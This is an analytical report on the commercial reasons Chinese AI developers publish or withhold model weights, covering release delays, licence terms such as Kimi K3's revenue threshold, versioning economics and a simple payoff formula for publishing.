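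ByteDance doesn't rely on exclusive models in all its products. In November 2026 it added Moonshot's Kimi, Z.ai's GLM and DeepSeek's models to Doubao's work product, according to Yicai's *AI进化速递丨百度发布两款文心应用模型* (2026). All three developers publish the weights of major models, so competitors can offer many of the same ones. ByteDance evidently expects customers to stay for other reasons, such as the surrounding tools or the convenience of having everything in one place. This weakens Wu's argument, at least for office software. ByteDance also benefits from its rivals' open models while keeping its own flagship closed.

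### ByteDance has not explained why its flagships are closed

Zhang Yiming, ByteDance's founder, had never publicly discussed the company's closed approach when Zimubang wrote about it in August 2026. His silence was noticeable because Liang Wenfeng, the founder of its competitor DeepSeek, had just told investors that DeepSeek would publish even its strongest model and that he saw no benefit in ByteDance's approach.

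A news summary that month in DoNews' *字节Seed* reported that Zhang was committed to proprietary models developed entirely in-house. It gave no reason for the policy, which has more to do with how ByteDance trains its models than with who may download them.

Zhang had told the Seed team in July that it would not rely on distillation, in which a model learns from the outputs of another, usually larger, model, even if it fell behind for a time. A developer can send millions of questions to a rival's service and train its own model on the answers. According to TechNode's *Zhang Yiming Says ByteDance's Seed Team Won't Rely on AI Distillation* (2026), the remarks came from an internal meeting and don't amount to a ban on every form of the method. ByteDance could, for instance, still use one of its own large models to train a small one. Fan (2026) writes in *张一鸣谈字节AI* that Zhang told staff not to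 use other people's outputs to gain a brief place at the top of the rankings.

Zhu gave the reasons on 3 December 2026, at an award ceremony for young researchers. Deng and Zhang describe his talk as the first in which a Seed manager set out the division's technical thinking to outsiders. He conceded that distillation was the easiest way to release a fairly strong model within months, but he had two objections:

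- Rivals' reasoning will become less useful to copy. Models increasingly work through problems in internal numbers rather than readable text, so the reasoning that an outsider can collect will be odd and incomplete.
- Distilled data hides mistakes. If a team adds trillions of tokens of a rival's good answers late in training, its model improves quickly, but the team can no longer tell whether its own earlier work was any good.

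Both are reasons to learn how to build a model without help, but they don't explain keeping the finished model private, since a company can refuse to copy its rivals and still let them download its work. Deng and Zhang condensed the talk into 25 points, none of which explains why the flagships are closed or mentions the danger of misuse. ByteDance has therefore given no public reason for the policy, and any explanation has to be inferred from its behaviour.

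ByteDance may be protecting its training data. Zhang told staff in November that a shortage of data was Seed's most pressing problem. Zhu estimated that the leading American companies train on close to 200 trillion tokens, several times what Chinese companies have, and that models wrote at least half of them. Producing 100 trillion good tokens might require generating 1,000 trillion and discarding most of them. ByteDance is paying to produce its own data and buying more from others.

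Anyone with a model's weights can generate unlimited text from it and train another model on that text, and no host can stop them. A company that had spent heavily on data might therefore keep its weights private and publish only its designs, which reveal little about the data. ByteDance does roughly this, but Zhu did not make this argument, and the company would also do the same if it wanted to protect Volcano Engine's sales.

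### Baidu opened one generation and closed the next

Robin Li, Baidu's founder and chief executive, was for years China's best-known defender of closed models. In 2024 he argued that open models would fall further and further behind. He also said that closed models were cheaper to use in practice, because customers of a hosted service share processors and development costs. A company that runs its own copy pays for hardware that may sit idle at night, while a host can use those hours to serve other customers.

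Li's point about cost is a good argument for renting a model but a weaker one for keeping it closed, because a cloud company can share processors among the customers of an open model just as easily. However, that company may contribute nothing to the cost of developing the model.

DeepSeek's success in January 2025 changed Baidu's policy. Baidu put ERNIE 4.5 on sale in March and published the weights on 30 June, in ten sizes and under Apache 2.0. Meinhardt and colleagues cite Baidu as a company that gave up a closed strategy and began to publish some of its flagships. Hugging Face connects the change with Baidu's other businesses. Baidu makes PaddlePaddle, a free software framework for building neural networks, and owns the chip company Kunlunxin. Developers who adopt an open ERNIE model may then use both.

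Baidu openly released its top models for only one generation. It launched ERNIE 5.0 in January 2026 on its app, its website and its cloud platform Qianfan, according to DoNews' *百度文心*. The model has 2.4 trillion parameters, more than five times as many as the largest ERNIE 4.5 model. ERNIE 5.1 followed in May, also as a hosted model. Baidu left the older models available but kept the new ones closed.

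In November Baidu began publishing models again, this time from lower in its range. The first, released on 5 November, was ERNIE 5.5 Flash Base. A base model has learned from text but has not yet had the training that makes it a useful assistant, and companies with their own data often want one so that they can finish the training themselves. Zhidx's *280B总参数、14B激活！百度开源文心5.5 Flash Base，拿下同尺寸SOTA* (2026) reports that Baidu compared the model with base models of similar size from DeepSeek, Tencent and the phone maker Xiaomi, and claimed the lead in several areas. Developers could by then choose from several free Chinese base models of about this size, so Baidu would have had little to gain by selling access to another.

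According to *低调追赶的文心，一口气打出了快、省、开源三张牌* (Zhou and Lin, 2026), Baidu put the finished assistant, ERNIE 5.5 Flash Preview, on its website and API on 11 November and promised the weights by the 25th. It published them a day early. The model has about a ninth as many parameters as ERNIE 5.0 and uses only 14 billion of them for each token, which makes it fast and cheap to run. Baidu charges half as much for it at quiet times as at busy ones, applying Li's old argument about idle processors to the pricing of an open model.

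The Flash model is small only by comparison with ERNIE 5.0. It came second among open models and fourth among Chinese ones on CodeArena WebDev, which ranks models on building websites, according to Ziniu News' *2800 亿参数、140 亿激活，文心 5.5 Flash Preview 正式开源* (2026). The far larger Kimi K3.1 Pro and Qwen3.8-Max ranked above it. Building websites is a narrow test, but Baidu clearly did not publish only outdated models.

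New management may have contributed to the change. In July, Baidu put Sun Tianxiang in charge of developing its general models. He had led work on MOSS, one of the first open Chinese chatbots. Zhou and Lin also note that ERNIE had started early but attracted less attention than people expected. A company in that position gains more from releasing a free model than a company whose products are already well known.

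Baidu continues to sell models that it developed for its own products. On 12 November it offered businesses ERNIE Lightning, which it had first built for Baidu Search, through Qianfan's API. Search needs a model that can handle complicated requests and still answer huge numbers of people quickly. Baidu had a fast model serve users while a slower one judged its answers and gave feedback to improve it. *百度发布两款应用模型，李彦宏：会持续研发基础大模型* (Zhao, 2026) quotes Li as promising to develop more advanced general models and to optimise models for applications. He did not say in those remarks which of them Baidu would publish.

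### Tencent now publishes its flagship

Descriptions of Tencent's models go out of date quickly. In early 2025 its strongest language models, Hunyuan TurboS and T1, were available only as hosted services. Tencent also put DeepSeek's R1 into its main consumer products soon after its release. When Tencent began to publish more of its own work that May, it concentrated on images, video and 3D objects, according to Hugging Face. At that point, it was reasonable to conclude that Tencent published specialised models and kept its main language models closed.

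By July 2026 this was no longer true. Tencent released a preview of Hy3 in late April and published the finished model's weights the day it launched, 6 July. Zhong (2026), in *腾讯混元Hy3模型正式开源*, reports that 270 Tencent specialists compared Hy3 with Z.ai's GLM-5.1 on tasks from their work, without knowing which model had produced which answer. They gave Hy3 an average of 2.67 out of 4 and GLM-5.1 an average of 2.51. The lead is modest and the judges worked for Tencent, but the result suggests that Tencent considered the model competitive when it published the weights.

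Tencent also used Hy3 in its own products. It added the model to Yuanbao on the day of the release, according to Yicai's *AI进化速递丨腾讯开源混元Hy3模型* (2026). A Tencent press release also lists the office and programming assistants WorkBuddy and CodeBuddy, among other services. A competitor could therefore download Hy3 and build a rival to Yuanbao with it, a situation Wu argues companies should avoid.

Tencent did the same with its next flagship, Hy4. It launched Hy4 on 4 November and published the weights sixteen days later, after publishing those of the smaller Hy4 flash. Hy4 has 770 billion parameters, about 2.6 times as many as Hy3, and uses 49 billion for each token. TechNode's *Tencent releases Hy4 model weights with million-token context* (2026) lists image and video understanding among Hy4's features. Alibaba, by contrast, removed image and video input from the downloadable version of Qwen3.8-Max.

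Tencent licenses Hy4 under Apache 2.0, which is less restrictive than the licences Alibaba and Moonshot attach to their biggest open models. ByteDance, for example, could offer Hy4 on Volcano Engine without paying Tencent. Tencent also supplies materials for training the model further and a document on its safety tests.

Tencent may still keep some specialised or experimental language models private, but the model it presents as its flagship is open, as was the previous one. Its experience with DeepSeek may have made it easier to release them. Tencent had already run its consumer products on DeepSeek's model, which anyone could download, so it knew that an app didn't need exclusive technology. People may choose Yuanbao because it works with other Tencent services, regardless of which model it uses.

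### Older, smaller or outside the product

ByteDance generally publishes smaller models and keeps the ones in its products closed. The models it publishes are not necessarily older, however. Seed-OSS, for example, was new when ByteDance published it and had never been the flagship. ByteDance has also not released its former flagships after replacing them with better ones, even though doing so would no longer reveal its best work. If the company withheld models only to protect its lead in capability, it would have little reason to keep the outdated ones closed.

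Baidu only partly fits this pattern. It published ERNIE 4.5 while that was still a current flagship, and the open ERNIE 5.5 Flash Preview is newer than the closed ERNIE 5.1. In 2026, model size predicted Baidu's choices better than age did. Use in a product is a poor predictor, because Baidu also offers the open Flash model on its own website. It did, however, keep the model it had built for search available only through an API.

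The rule doesn't hold at all for Tencent, which published its newest and largest general model and had used its previous open flagship directly in its apps. Tencent and ByteDance both have popular consumer products and a cloud business, yet they made opposite choices, so having a large product evidently doesn't force a company to keep the model behind it closed.

Their positions in the market may explain more. Doubao is the most popular AI app in China, so ByteDance has less need for the attention it would get from publishing its flagship model. Tencent, with Yuanbao, and Baidu, with ERNIE, are trying to catch up, and free models give developers a reason to notice them. Three companies are too few to establish this, and Tencent's managers may simply believe in openness more than ByteDance's do. One test would be whether ByteDance starts publishing larger models if Doubao loses its lead.

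## Which models do DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai and MiniMax keep closed?

DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai and MiniMax normally publish their flagship models. Of their main language models since the start of 2025, only Z.ai's GLM-5-Turbo has clearly stayed closed. None of the four has a cloud business or a family of apps to protect on the scale of Alibaba's or Tencent's. They still restrict some models, mostly by selling them for a while before publishing them, or by publishing them under licences that limit who may profit from them.

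| Developer | Launch | Model | Weights | Licence or access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | January 2025 | R1 | Open | MIT |
| DeepSeek | 24 April 2026 | V4-Pro and V4-Flash (previews) | Open at launch | Open-source licence |
| DeepSeek | 10 September 2026 | V4.1-Flash | Open at launch | MIT |
| Moonshot | July 2025 | Kimi K2 | Open | Modified MIT |
| Moonshot | By June 2026 | Kimi K2.5 and K2.6 | Open | Modified MIT |
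| Moonshot | 12 June 2026 | Kimi K2.7-Code | Open at launch | Modified MIT |
| Moonshot | 16 July 2026 | Kimi K3 | Open after 11 days | Kimi K3 License |
| Moonshot | October 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Open after less than two weeks | – |
| Z.ai | Mid-2025 | GLM-4.5 | Open | MIT |
| Z.ai | December 2025 | GLM-4.7 | Open | MIT |
| Z.ai | 11 February 2026 | GLM-5 | Open at launch | MIT |
| Z.ai | Mid-March 2026 | GLM-5-Turbo | Closed | API and subscription |
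| Z.ai | By 8 April 2026 | GLM-5.1 | Open | MIT |
| Z.ai | 13 June 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Open, after paying subscribers had it | MIT |
| Z.ai | 14 August 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Open after 11 days | Z.ai's own licence |
| Z.ai | August 2026 | GLM-5.3-Flash | Open after an anonymous trial | MIT |
| MiniMax | Late 2025 | M2 | Open | MIT |
| MiniMax | 12 February 2026 | M2.5 | Open at launch | Modified MIT |
| MiniMax | 18 March 2026 | M2.7 | Open after 25 days | Non-commercial |
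| MiniMax | 1 June 2026 | M3 | Open, promised within ten days | MiniMax Community License |

### DeepSeek sells the model it publishes

DeepSeek does not appear to have kept any general language model closed since R1. It put previews of V4-Pro and V4-Flash on Hugging Face the day it announced them (The Next Web, *DeepSeek returns with V4-Pro and V4-Flash, a year after its 'Sputnik moment'*). In September it did the same with the 552-billion-parameter V4.1-Flash. Brand and Lambert (2026) include an October update of that model in *Latest open artifacts (#25)*, their regular survey of open releases.

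DeepSeek released its V3 model under its own licence, then switched to the MIT License with R1. That choice influenced other developers. Many Chinese developers adopted MIT or Apache 2.0 later in 2025, according to Brand and Lambert's *Latest open artifacts (#24)* (2026).

Customers can keep using an open model after its developer stops selling it, which they can't do with a closed one. DeepSeek said that V4.1-Flash beat its flagship, V4-Pro, on coding and agent tasks at a lower price. Four days after launching V4.1-Flash, DeepSeek was due to start sending it every request for V4-Pro, according to The Next Web's *DeepSeek launches V4.1-Flash and retires V4-Pro, its flagship model*. Customers who preferred V4-Pro could still run it themselves or rent it from another host.

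DeepSeek serves its customers with V4.1-Flash, a model that competitors can download. ByteDance does the opposite with Doubao. But DeepSeek has kept private some of the software that runs its service. On 2 December 2026 it published the code it uses to run the model on Huawei's Ascend chips. Cui (2026), in *DeepSeek再开源，这次又突破了什么？*, reports that several other components were not yet public, including the system that stores earlier computations so that many machines can reuse them. In DeepSeek's service, 97.2 per cent of the input was already in this store. This saves a great deal of repeated work, so a competitor with the same weights but a worse store would have higher costs.

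DeepSeek may eventually keep a model closed by hosting it without publishing its weights. A policy it published on 3 December requires separate approvals for these two steps, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026).

### GLM-5-Turbo, the exception

Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, published the 744-billion-parameter model GLM-5 in February 2026. About a month later it launched GLM-5-Turbo, a closed variant for OpenClaw, a popular program for running AI agents. It introduced subscription plans for OpenClaw users at the same time, according to CnTechPost's *Zhipu launches GLM-5-Turbo model optimized for OpenClaw scenarios* (2026).

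The closed model, GLM-5-Turbo, was not clearly better than the open GLM-5. Z.ai tuned it for long chains of actions, while GLM-5 remained the company's broader flagship. In VentureBeat's comparison of the two on OpenRouter, GLM-5-Turbo made errors in 0.67 per cent of its calls to outside tools, such as a search engine, compared with 2.33 to 6.41 per cent for GLM-5, depending on the host. GLM-5-Turbo also completed requests a little faster, although it took longer to start answering. These figures partly reflect differences between the hosts, because five other companies hosted GLM-5 while only Z.ai hosted GLM-5-Turbo.

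The number of hosts is probably the best clue to why Z.ai kept the model closed. Anyone could sell GLM-5, but a business that wanted the version for agents had to buy it from Z.ai. Even so, Z.ai charged slightly less for it than for GLM-5, at $0.96 instead of $1.00 per million input tokens and the same $3.20 per million output tokens. The company had listed its shares in Hong Kong in January, so it may have cared more about winning subscribers than about the margin on each token. VentureBeat's account of the launch mentions no safety reason for keeping the model closed.

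Z.ai said that GLM-5-Turbo's capabilities and findings would go into its next open model, but it did not promise to publish GLM-5-Turbo itself. About three weeks later it published GLM-5.1, which TechBriefly (2026) reports was optimised for coding agents and made compatible with OpenClaw. Outsiders can't tell how much of GLM-5-Turbo went into GLM-5.1, but if most of it did, Z.ai kept its advantage for only a few weeks.

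Commercial value explains better than capability or risk why Z.ai kept GLM-5-Turbo closed. The model was aimed at customers who were likely to pay. It was not Z.ai's general flagship, and no one has reported that it was unusually dangerous. But it is only one model, and Z.ai has published stronger ones since.

### Weights that arrive later

Until a developer releases a delayed model, it has only promised to make the model open. Two days after Moonshot launched Kimi K3, the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM* (2026) called it the largest open-source model in the world, although nobody could download it for another nine days.

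Outsiders also had to guess about K3's design. DeepLearning.AI's *Kimi K3 Reveals How A Giant Frontier AI Model Works* estimated that K3 used 50 billion parameters for each token, but the model card released with the weights lists 104 billion. A company that planned its hardware around the estimate would have needed about twice as much computation per token as it expected.

In spring 2026 it was unclear whether Chinese developers would keep releasing weights at all. In *China's AI Companies Are Going Closed Source*, the newsletter ChinaTalk announced the end of the era of open releases, citing GLM-5-Turbo and two hosted models from Alibaba, Qwen3.6-Plus and Qwen3.5-Omni. It argued that Chinese developers had far less funding than American ones and needed paying customers. It predicted that even a spectacular V4 from DeepSeek would not change that.

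The models that developers launched around then had different fates:

- MiniMax announced M2.7 on 18 March and published the weights on 12 April, after 25 days, the longest delay among these four developers whose length is known. Dataconomy gives the April date.
- Z.ai kept GLM-5-Turbo closed but published GLM-5.1.
- Alibaba kept Qwen3.6-Plus closed.
- DeepSeek published V4 on the day it launched, 24 April.

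At least in 2026, these four companies responded to their need for money by changing the timing and licences of their flagship releases, but they kept publishing the models. ChinaTalk was right about the need but predicted a different response.

From June onwards, the developers usually gave a date for releasing the weights. MiniMax launched M3 on 1 June and promised the weights within ten days, according to The Decoder. It created the download page on 2 June, but may have added the files later. Moonshot put up a countdown page on Hugging Face for K3, promised the weights by 27 July and released them on that date. Z.ai promised to release GLM-5.3's weights two weeks after the model's launch on 14 August. noze's *GLM-5.3* dates their release to 25 August, three days early. In the autumn, Moonshot also released Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights as promised.

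Some delays had no announced end. According to Dataconomy, Z.ai gave GLM-5.2 to paying subscribers on 13 June, before the full release, and it released the weights within weeks. By the end of 2026, customers had good reason to believe these developers when they promised a release date. A general statement that a future model would benefit from a closed one, like Z.ai's statement about GLM-5-Turbo, committed the developer to much less.

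### What developers do with the delay

The simplest use of a release delay is to sell the model without competition. Moonshot probably gained only a modest amount from its eleven-day delay. According to Fortune, Moonshot's financial adviser put its annual recurring revenue at more than $200 million in May, which is about $6 million per eleven days across its whole business. K3 was much more popular than earlier models, but Moonshot had too little computing power to serve many more customers, however long it kept the weights private.

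Other uses of the delay may have mattered more. K3 went on sale unfinished, with only its highest level of reasoning effort. Moonshot promised lower levels later, and the model card lists all three. Along with the weights, Moonshot also published a technical report and some of its infrastructure, including software for running large numbers of agents, as The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* describes. Preparing all this takes time, and a company that waits until everything is ready before launching loses weeks of sales.

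Moonshot also launched K3 without disclosing its licence, which it published with the weights. Seven hosts were offering K3 that same day, so the company may well have spent part of the eleven days negotiating with them.

In June, Moonshot published Kimi K2.7-Code, a model for programmers, on the day it launched and under the company's older, looser licence, according to Digital Applied (2026). Five weeks later it delayed publishing K3 and tightened the terms. K3 was a far more valuable product, with output tokens that cost five times as much as Kimi K2.5's, which suggests that money had something to do with the change.

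Z.ai ran an anonymous trial of GLM-5.3-Flash, offering it free on OpenRouter under the name Ox Alpha. Users spent days guessing who had made it and how large it was. Some thought it had more than a trillion parameters, but it has about 321 billion. Brand and Lambert describe such trials as a familiar way for Chinese developers to attract attention. Anonymous trials also help to answer the common accusation that a developer has trained a model to do well on particular tests, because people form an opinion of the model before they know who made it.

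Z.ai gave a safety reason only for GLM-5.3. According to its model card, *GLM-5.3*, the model's hacking ability had improved faster than the company expected. It scored 54.4 per cent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks, up from 24.4 per cent for GLM-5.2. Z.ai said it would use the two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, and it gave selected security partners early access. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company also admitted it could not control how people used or changed the model after publication.

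During the two weeks, the partners could look for dangerous behaviour and use the model to find and repair flaws in their own software before attackers had the model. Z.ai says its GLM models have already found more than 2,400 flaws. But repairs to widely used software often take longer than two weeks to reach everyone who runs it, so the head start was small.

A fixed date also limits what the tests can achieve. If Z.ai had already decided to publish after two weeks, a bad result would have forced it to break a public promise. It could instead have promised to publish once the model passed certain tests. Nothing about the early publication indicates that Z.ai found a serious problem, but that doesn't prove there was none.

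GLM-5.3's delay was the same length as K3's, if noze's date is right. Z.ai said it delayed GLM-5.3 because of the danger of misuse, whereas DeepLearning.AI's account of K3's launch mentions no such reason. Yet DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that government institutes in the United States and Britain also tested K3 in July. A developer's stated reason is better evidence of a delay's purpose than the delay's length, and a change to the model or a postponed release would be better evidence still.

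### What K3's licence reserves for Moonshot

In July the five most-used models on OpenRouter were all Chinese and open-weight, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency*. But OpenRouter customers can often choose a host other than the developer. Moonshot changed its licence with K3 to limit competition from other hosts.

Willison notes that the licence for Kimi K2 added only one condition to the usual MIT terms, requiring very large products to display the model's name. K3's licence keeps that condition and adds the $20 million limit for companies with a "Model as a Service" business. Moonshot AI defines such a business as one that gives others access to a language model, or to tools for training it further, with "meaningful control" over the inputs, settings or training data.

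Some examples show where the limit falls:

- A cloud company with $30 million in revenue that rents out language models through an API needs an agreement. One with $5 million does not.
- A bank with $10 billion in revenue can build K3 into a customer-service chatbot without one, because its customers use a particular feature and don't control the model.
- A marketplace that only passes requests to other companies' servers does not count as a host.
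- A customer that uses K3 through Moonshot or one of its certified partners is exempt from both the agreement and the display rule.

The condition covers more than hosting. A company that runs such a business and exceeds the limit needs Moonshot's agreement before it uses K3 for "any commercial purpose". Amazon, for instance, would need that agreement to put its own copy of K3 in a shopping assistant, but a retailer with no cloud business would not. The requirement still applies if the company retrains the model first, because the terms also cover works derived from it.

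The licence sets no price for these agreements and does not require Moonshot to sign one, so Moonshot can ask for a share of the revenue, set conditions or refuse. This lets Moonshot offer K3 as a free download while requiring the companies best able to undercut it to get permission first. The licence makes no exception for Alibaba and Tencent, which both run large clouds and are among Moonshot's investors.

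K3's licence gives Moonshot much of the commercial protection of a closed model with fewer of the drawbacks. Small companies, researchers and most ordinary businesses can still build on K3, and large hosts can supply the computing power that Moonshot lacks. But the protection depends on companies obeying the licence, and Moonshot might have to enforce it in a foreign court.

The agreements also create a political risk for Moonshot. Previously, a host could download a Kimi model and sell access without dealing with Moonshot. Interconnected cites Peter Harrell, a former Biden administration official, who was unsure whether American courts would let the government forbid such sales, since a download might count as an exempt transfer of information. A contract with a Chinese company is much easier to restrict. The Commerce Department could try to block it as a risky transaction with a foreign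 adversary, or the government could put Moonshot on a sanctions list. Moonshot may then lose the American hosts it hoped to earn money from.

### Other licences tightened too

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 and its earlier open GLM-5 models under the MIT License, but it wrote a new licence for GLM-5.3. Under the GLM-5.3 licence, a company that hosts models and has group revenue above $10 billion over twelve months must pass Z.ai's security review before using it commercially. This revenue threshold is 500 times Moonshot's. Everyone else has nearly the same rights as under the MIT License. The smaller GLM-5.3-Flash has no review requirement.

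A security review might lead a large host to watch for hacking, but like any licence condition, it does little to stop criminals. Because Z.ai determines the scope and method, the review could also give the company some influence over its biggest competitors.

MiniMax tightened its license terms the most. It released M2 under the MIT License and M2.5 under a modified version, then prohibited all commercial use of M2.7 without its written permission, according to SemiAnalysis' *MiniMax M2.5 / M2.7*. M2.7 had almost the same architecture and size as M2.5, so a jump in size doesn't explain the stricter terms. The terms were also confusing, and one user asked on the model's Hugging Face page whether writing a commercial program with M2.7's help counted as commercial use.

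MiniMax relaxed its terms somewhat with M3. According to SemiAnalysis, a business with annual revenue below $20 million only has to notify MiniMax once and display the words "Built with MiniMax M3". A larger business needs written permission for any commercial use, even if it doesn't host the model for others. For a bank or a manufacturer, this is stricter than Moonshot's rule, while for a large cloud company it is about as strict.

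DeepSeek has not followed them. It released V4.1-Flash under the MIT License two months after K3, so any cloud company may sell it. DeepSeek may have less to fear from other hosts because its low prices leave them little room to charge less. Fortune reports a price of $0.87 per million output tokens for V4, compared with $15 for K3.

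## Does commercial value explain which models stay closed?

As of early December 2026, three of the four developers with large cloud businesses (Alibaba, ByteDance and Baidu, but not Tencent) keep their flagship models closed, while DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai and MiniMax all publish theirs. The commercial explanation predicts this split, because a cloud company has more hosting revenue to lose. But the sample is only eight companies. If three of the eight were chosen at random, there would be a 1 in 14 chance that all three had large cloud businesses.

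The split also doesn't explain why a single company gives some models away and charges for others.

### Free models as samples and advertisements

Economists use the term "versioning" for selling a product at several levels of quality, so that customers sort themselves by how much they will pay. Software companies often give away a basic version and charge for a better one. An open-weight model works well as the free version because people run it on their own machines or rent someone else's, so the developer pays almost nothing to serve them. American companies such as OpenAI and Google do this too, publishing families of open models and reserving their most capable models for paid services, as Scientific American notes.

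The free model has to be good enough to attract people, but not so good that paying customers settle for it. Suppose a developer's best model is worth $100 a month to a customer and its free model is worth $40. The customer will pay at most $60 a month for the best model, because that is how much more it is worth than the free one. If the developer publishes a free model worth $70 to the same customer, the most it can charge for the best model falls to $30.

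A rival's free model can also draw customers away from a developer's paid model, and the developer has no control over it. Versioning, or giving away one model while charging for a better one, therefore works only while the paid model is ahead of every free one, including those from rivals. Lv (2026) argues in *China’s AI Giants Embrace Open Weights, Putting Pressure on Closed-Source Rivals* that closed developers are losing pricing power for this reason. His example is DeepSeek V4 Pro, which was officially released on the same day in August as the closed American model Grok 4.6. Both ranked in the top tier worldwide, but DeepSeek's model cost less than a seventh as much.

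A developer can limit its free version without making the model smaller. Kotasthane, Pai and Reddy (2026), in *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?*, point out that it can separate image input, tools and specialised training from the base model. It can then publish the weights of a model that reasons well and keep the extras for its API, much as Alibaba did with the text-only Qwen3.8-Max. Delaying a release is also a form of versioning, because customers who don't want to wait pay for earlier access.

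An open model can also advertise a developer's other products. Joe Tsai, Alibaba's chairman, has said that open models benefit the company by creating demand for computing. He contrasts companies like Alibaba, which also sell cloud services and applications, with "pure-play model developers", who struggle to make money from open models. Kotasthane and colleagues report that Alibaba's cloud revenue grew by 34 per cent in the year to the September quarter of 2025, and they attribute much of this to developers who built on free Qwen models. That figure doesn't separate those developers from customers who came for Alibaba's closed Max models.

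A cloud company also loses more if other hosts sell its best model, so publishing small models and keeping the flagship closed is a reasonable compromise. Alibaba did that for most of Qwen's history.

### When does publishing pay?

A simple rule combines these gains and losses. Publishing a model's weights pays when

**s(1 + g)m₁ + b > m₀**

where:

- **m₀** is the margin the developer earns on each unit of usage while the model is closed, meaning the price minus the cost of running the model.
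- **g** is the growth in total usage after release, so g = 2 means that usage triples.
- **s** is the share of that larger total that the developer still hosts.
- **m₁** is the developer's new margin per unit, which is usually lower because other hosts compete on price.
- **b** is the value of wider reach, such as new cloud customers, recruits or investors, divided by the original number of units.

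The rule doesn't include training costs because the developer has already paid them by the time it decides whether to publish.

In an example with invented numbers, a developer sells 100 units of a closed model at a margin of 2 per unit and earns 200. After it publishes the weights, total usage rises to 300 units, but the developer hosts only 30 per cent of them, or 90 units. Its margin falls to 1.20 per unit, so it earns 108. Publishing therefore leaves the developer better off only if wider reach is worth more than 92 to it, which is almost half of what it earned before. The table shows how this threshold changes under other assumptions.

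| Situation | Units the developer hosts | Margin per unit | Fees from other hosts | Total earned | Reach benefit needed per original unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | 100 | 2.00 | – | 200 | – |
| Open | 90 of 300 | 1.20 | – | 108 | 0.92 |
| Open, and the developer keeps half the usage | 150 of 300 | 1.20 | – | 180 | 0.20 |
| Open, but the price does not fall | 90 of 300 | 2.00 | – | 180 | 0.20 |
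| Open, and other hosts pay 0.30 per unit | 90 of 300 | 1.20 | 63 | 171 | 0.29 |

Growth in usage alone rarely makes up for the loss. With the same 30 per cent share and margin of 1.20, total usage would have to rise more than fivefold, to about 556 units, for the developer to earn as much from hosting as it did when the model was closed.

Fees from other hosts help much more, and Moonshot has sought them under its licence for Kimi K3. China Money Network's *Moonshot AI Firm Files for Hong Kong IPO, Eyes $3 Billion Raise* (2026) reports that the company was negotiating revenue-sharing agreements with Microsoft, Amazon and Google. According to a Tencent Tech headline at the end of August, it wanted a 30 per cent share. K3 went on sale on Amazon's platform on 18 September under such an agreement, according to DoNews' *AI变天，Kimi怎么补齐“月之暗面”？* (2026). In the example, a fee of about 0.44 on each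 of the 210 units hosted elsewhere would make publishing pay even without any benefit from wider reach.

A shortage of chips also reduces the revenue a developer loses by publishing. Suppose the developer can serve only 90 units whether or not it publishes, and earns 180 with a closed model. If it publishes the weights and other hosts charge the same price, as most did with K3 on the first day, it still earns 180, so even a small benefit from wider reach would justify publishing. It gives up only the chance to raise its price while customers are queuing.

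Kotasthane and colleagues doubt that a shortage of computing power explains much about which models stay closed. If it did, they argue, companies with plenty of chips would keep their models closed and companies with few would publish, yet Alibaba has China's largest cloud and had released the most open models. They also cite reports of idle capacity at Chinese cloud providers. But their count of Alibaba's releases includes many smaller models, and flagship models alone fit the shortage explanation fairly closely. Moonshot turned away subscribers in July, and idle chips at another company were little help unless that company could host K3, which publishing the weights allowed it to do.

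Rivals can also reduce the margin on a closed model. If a rival publishes an equally good model and m₀ drops from 2 to 1, the developer earns only 100 by staying closed but 108 by publishing, so it should publish even if wider reach is worth nothing.

Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, made a similar argument in March 2024, when his company's models were still closed. He said that opening a leading model would very likely be irrational, but that a developer that had fallen behind might do it because its model would otherwise have no value. In August 2025, after Moonshot had published Kimi K2, he said the decision was part belief and part strategy. He added that open weights didn't improve the base model but helped to find customers, such as a start-up that trains a legal assistant on K2. Such a start-up adds to b only if Moonshot eventually benefits from its success.

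### What the companies' accounts show

When Z.ai and MiniMax listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026, they had to explain their businesses to investors. According to ChinaTalk's *Zhipu and MiniMax IPO*, Z.ai predicted in its prospectus that open models would drive technical innovation while closed ones would "take the lead in commercial applications and enterprise services", which comes close to describing versioning.

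Z.ai had almost no hosting profit to protect when it began its current run of open flagships. In the first half of 2025, it earned 84.8 per cent of its revenue from customers who ran its models on their own premises, and it kept 59.1 per cent of that revenue after the direct costs of providing the service (its gross margin). Its cloud service brought in the other 15.2 per cent and ran at a tiny loss. The rule's m₀ was therefore about zero, so even a small benefit justified publishing GLM-4.5 that July. Publication also posed less of a threat to the on-premise business. ChinaTalk notes that public-sector customers prefer to run models on their own premises for privacy reasons, and many of them need help installing and adapting a model even if the file is free.

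Z.ai's revenue has since grown, reaching 954 million yuan (about $140 million) in the first half of 2026, five times as much as a year earlier. By August it was reporting an annualised rate of $1.6 billion, according to 晚点LatePost's *月之暗面向港交所秘密交表，正式启动 IPO*, although the company has not made clear what that figure counts. If API sales produced much of this growth, the rule predicts that Z.ai would become more protective. It became slightly more so, keeping GLM-5-Turbo closed and adding a condition for very large hosts to GLM-5.3's licence, but it continued to publish its flagships.

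In the first nine months of 2025, MiniMax earned 35.1 per cent of its revenue from Talkie and Xingye, apps in which people chat with invented characters, and 32.6 per cent from the video generator Hailuo. Its API and other business services brought in 28.9 per cent. A company with this mix of revenue seems to risk little by publishing a language model, since people subscribe to its apps for reasons other than the model.

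But the consumer products earned almost no profit. They brought in $38.0 million and cost MiniMax $36.2 million to run. The API and business services brought in $15.4 million and cost only about $4.8 million, producing roughly 85 per cent of the company's gross profit. Competing hosts would take customers from the API and business services. These services also include fixed-fee licences for companies to run MiniMax's models on their own systems, which nobody needs to buy for a model under the MIT License.

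These sales cover video and speech as well as text, so they overstate the revenue an open language model puts at risk. They still help explain why MiniMax moved within a few months from the MIT License to requiring written permission for commercial use.

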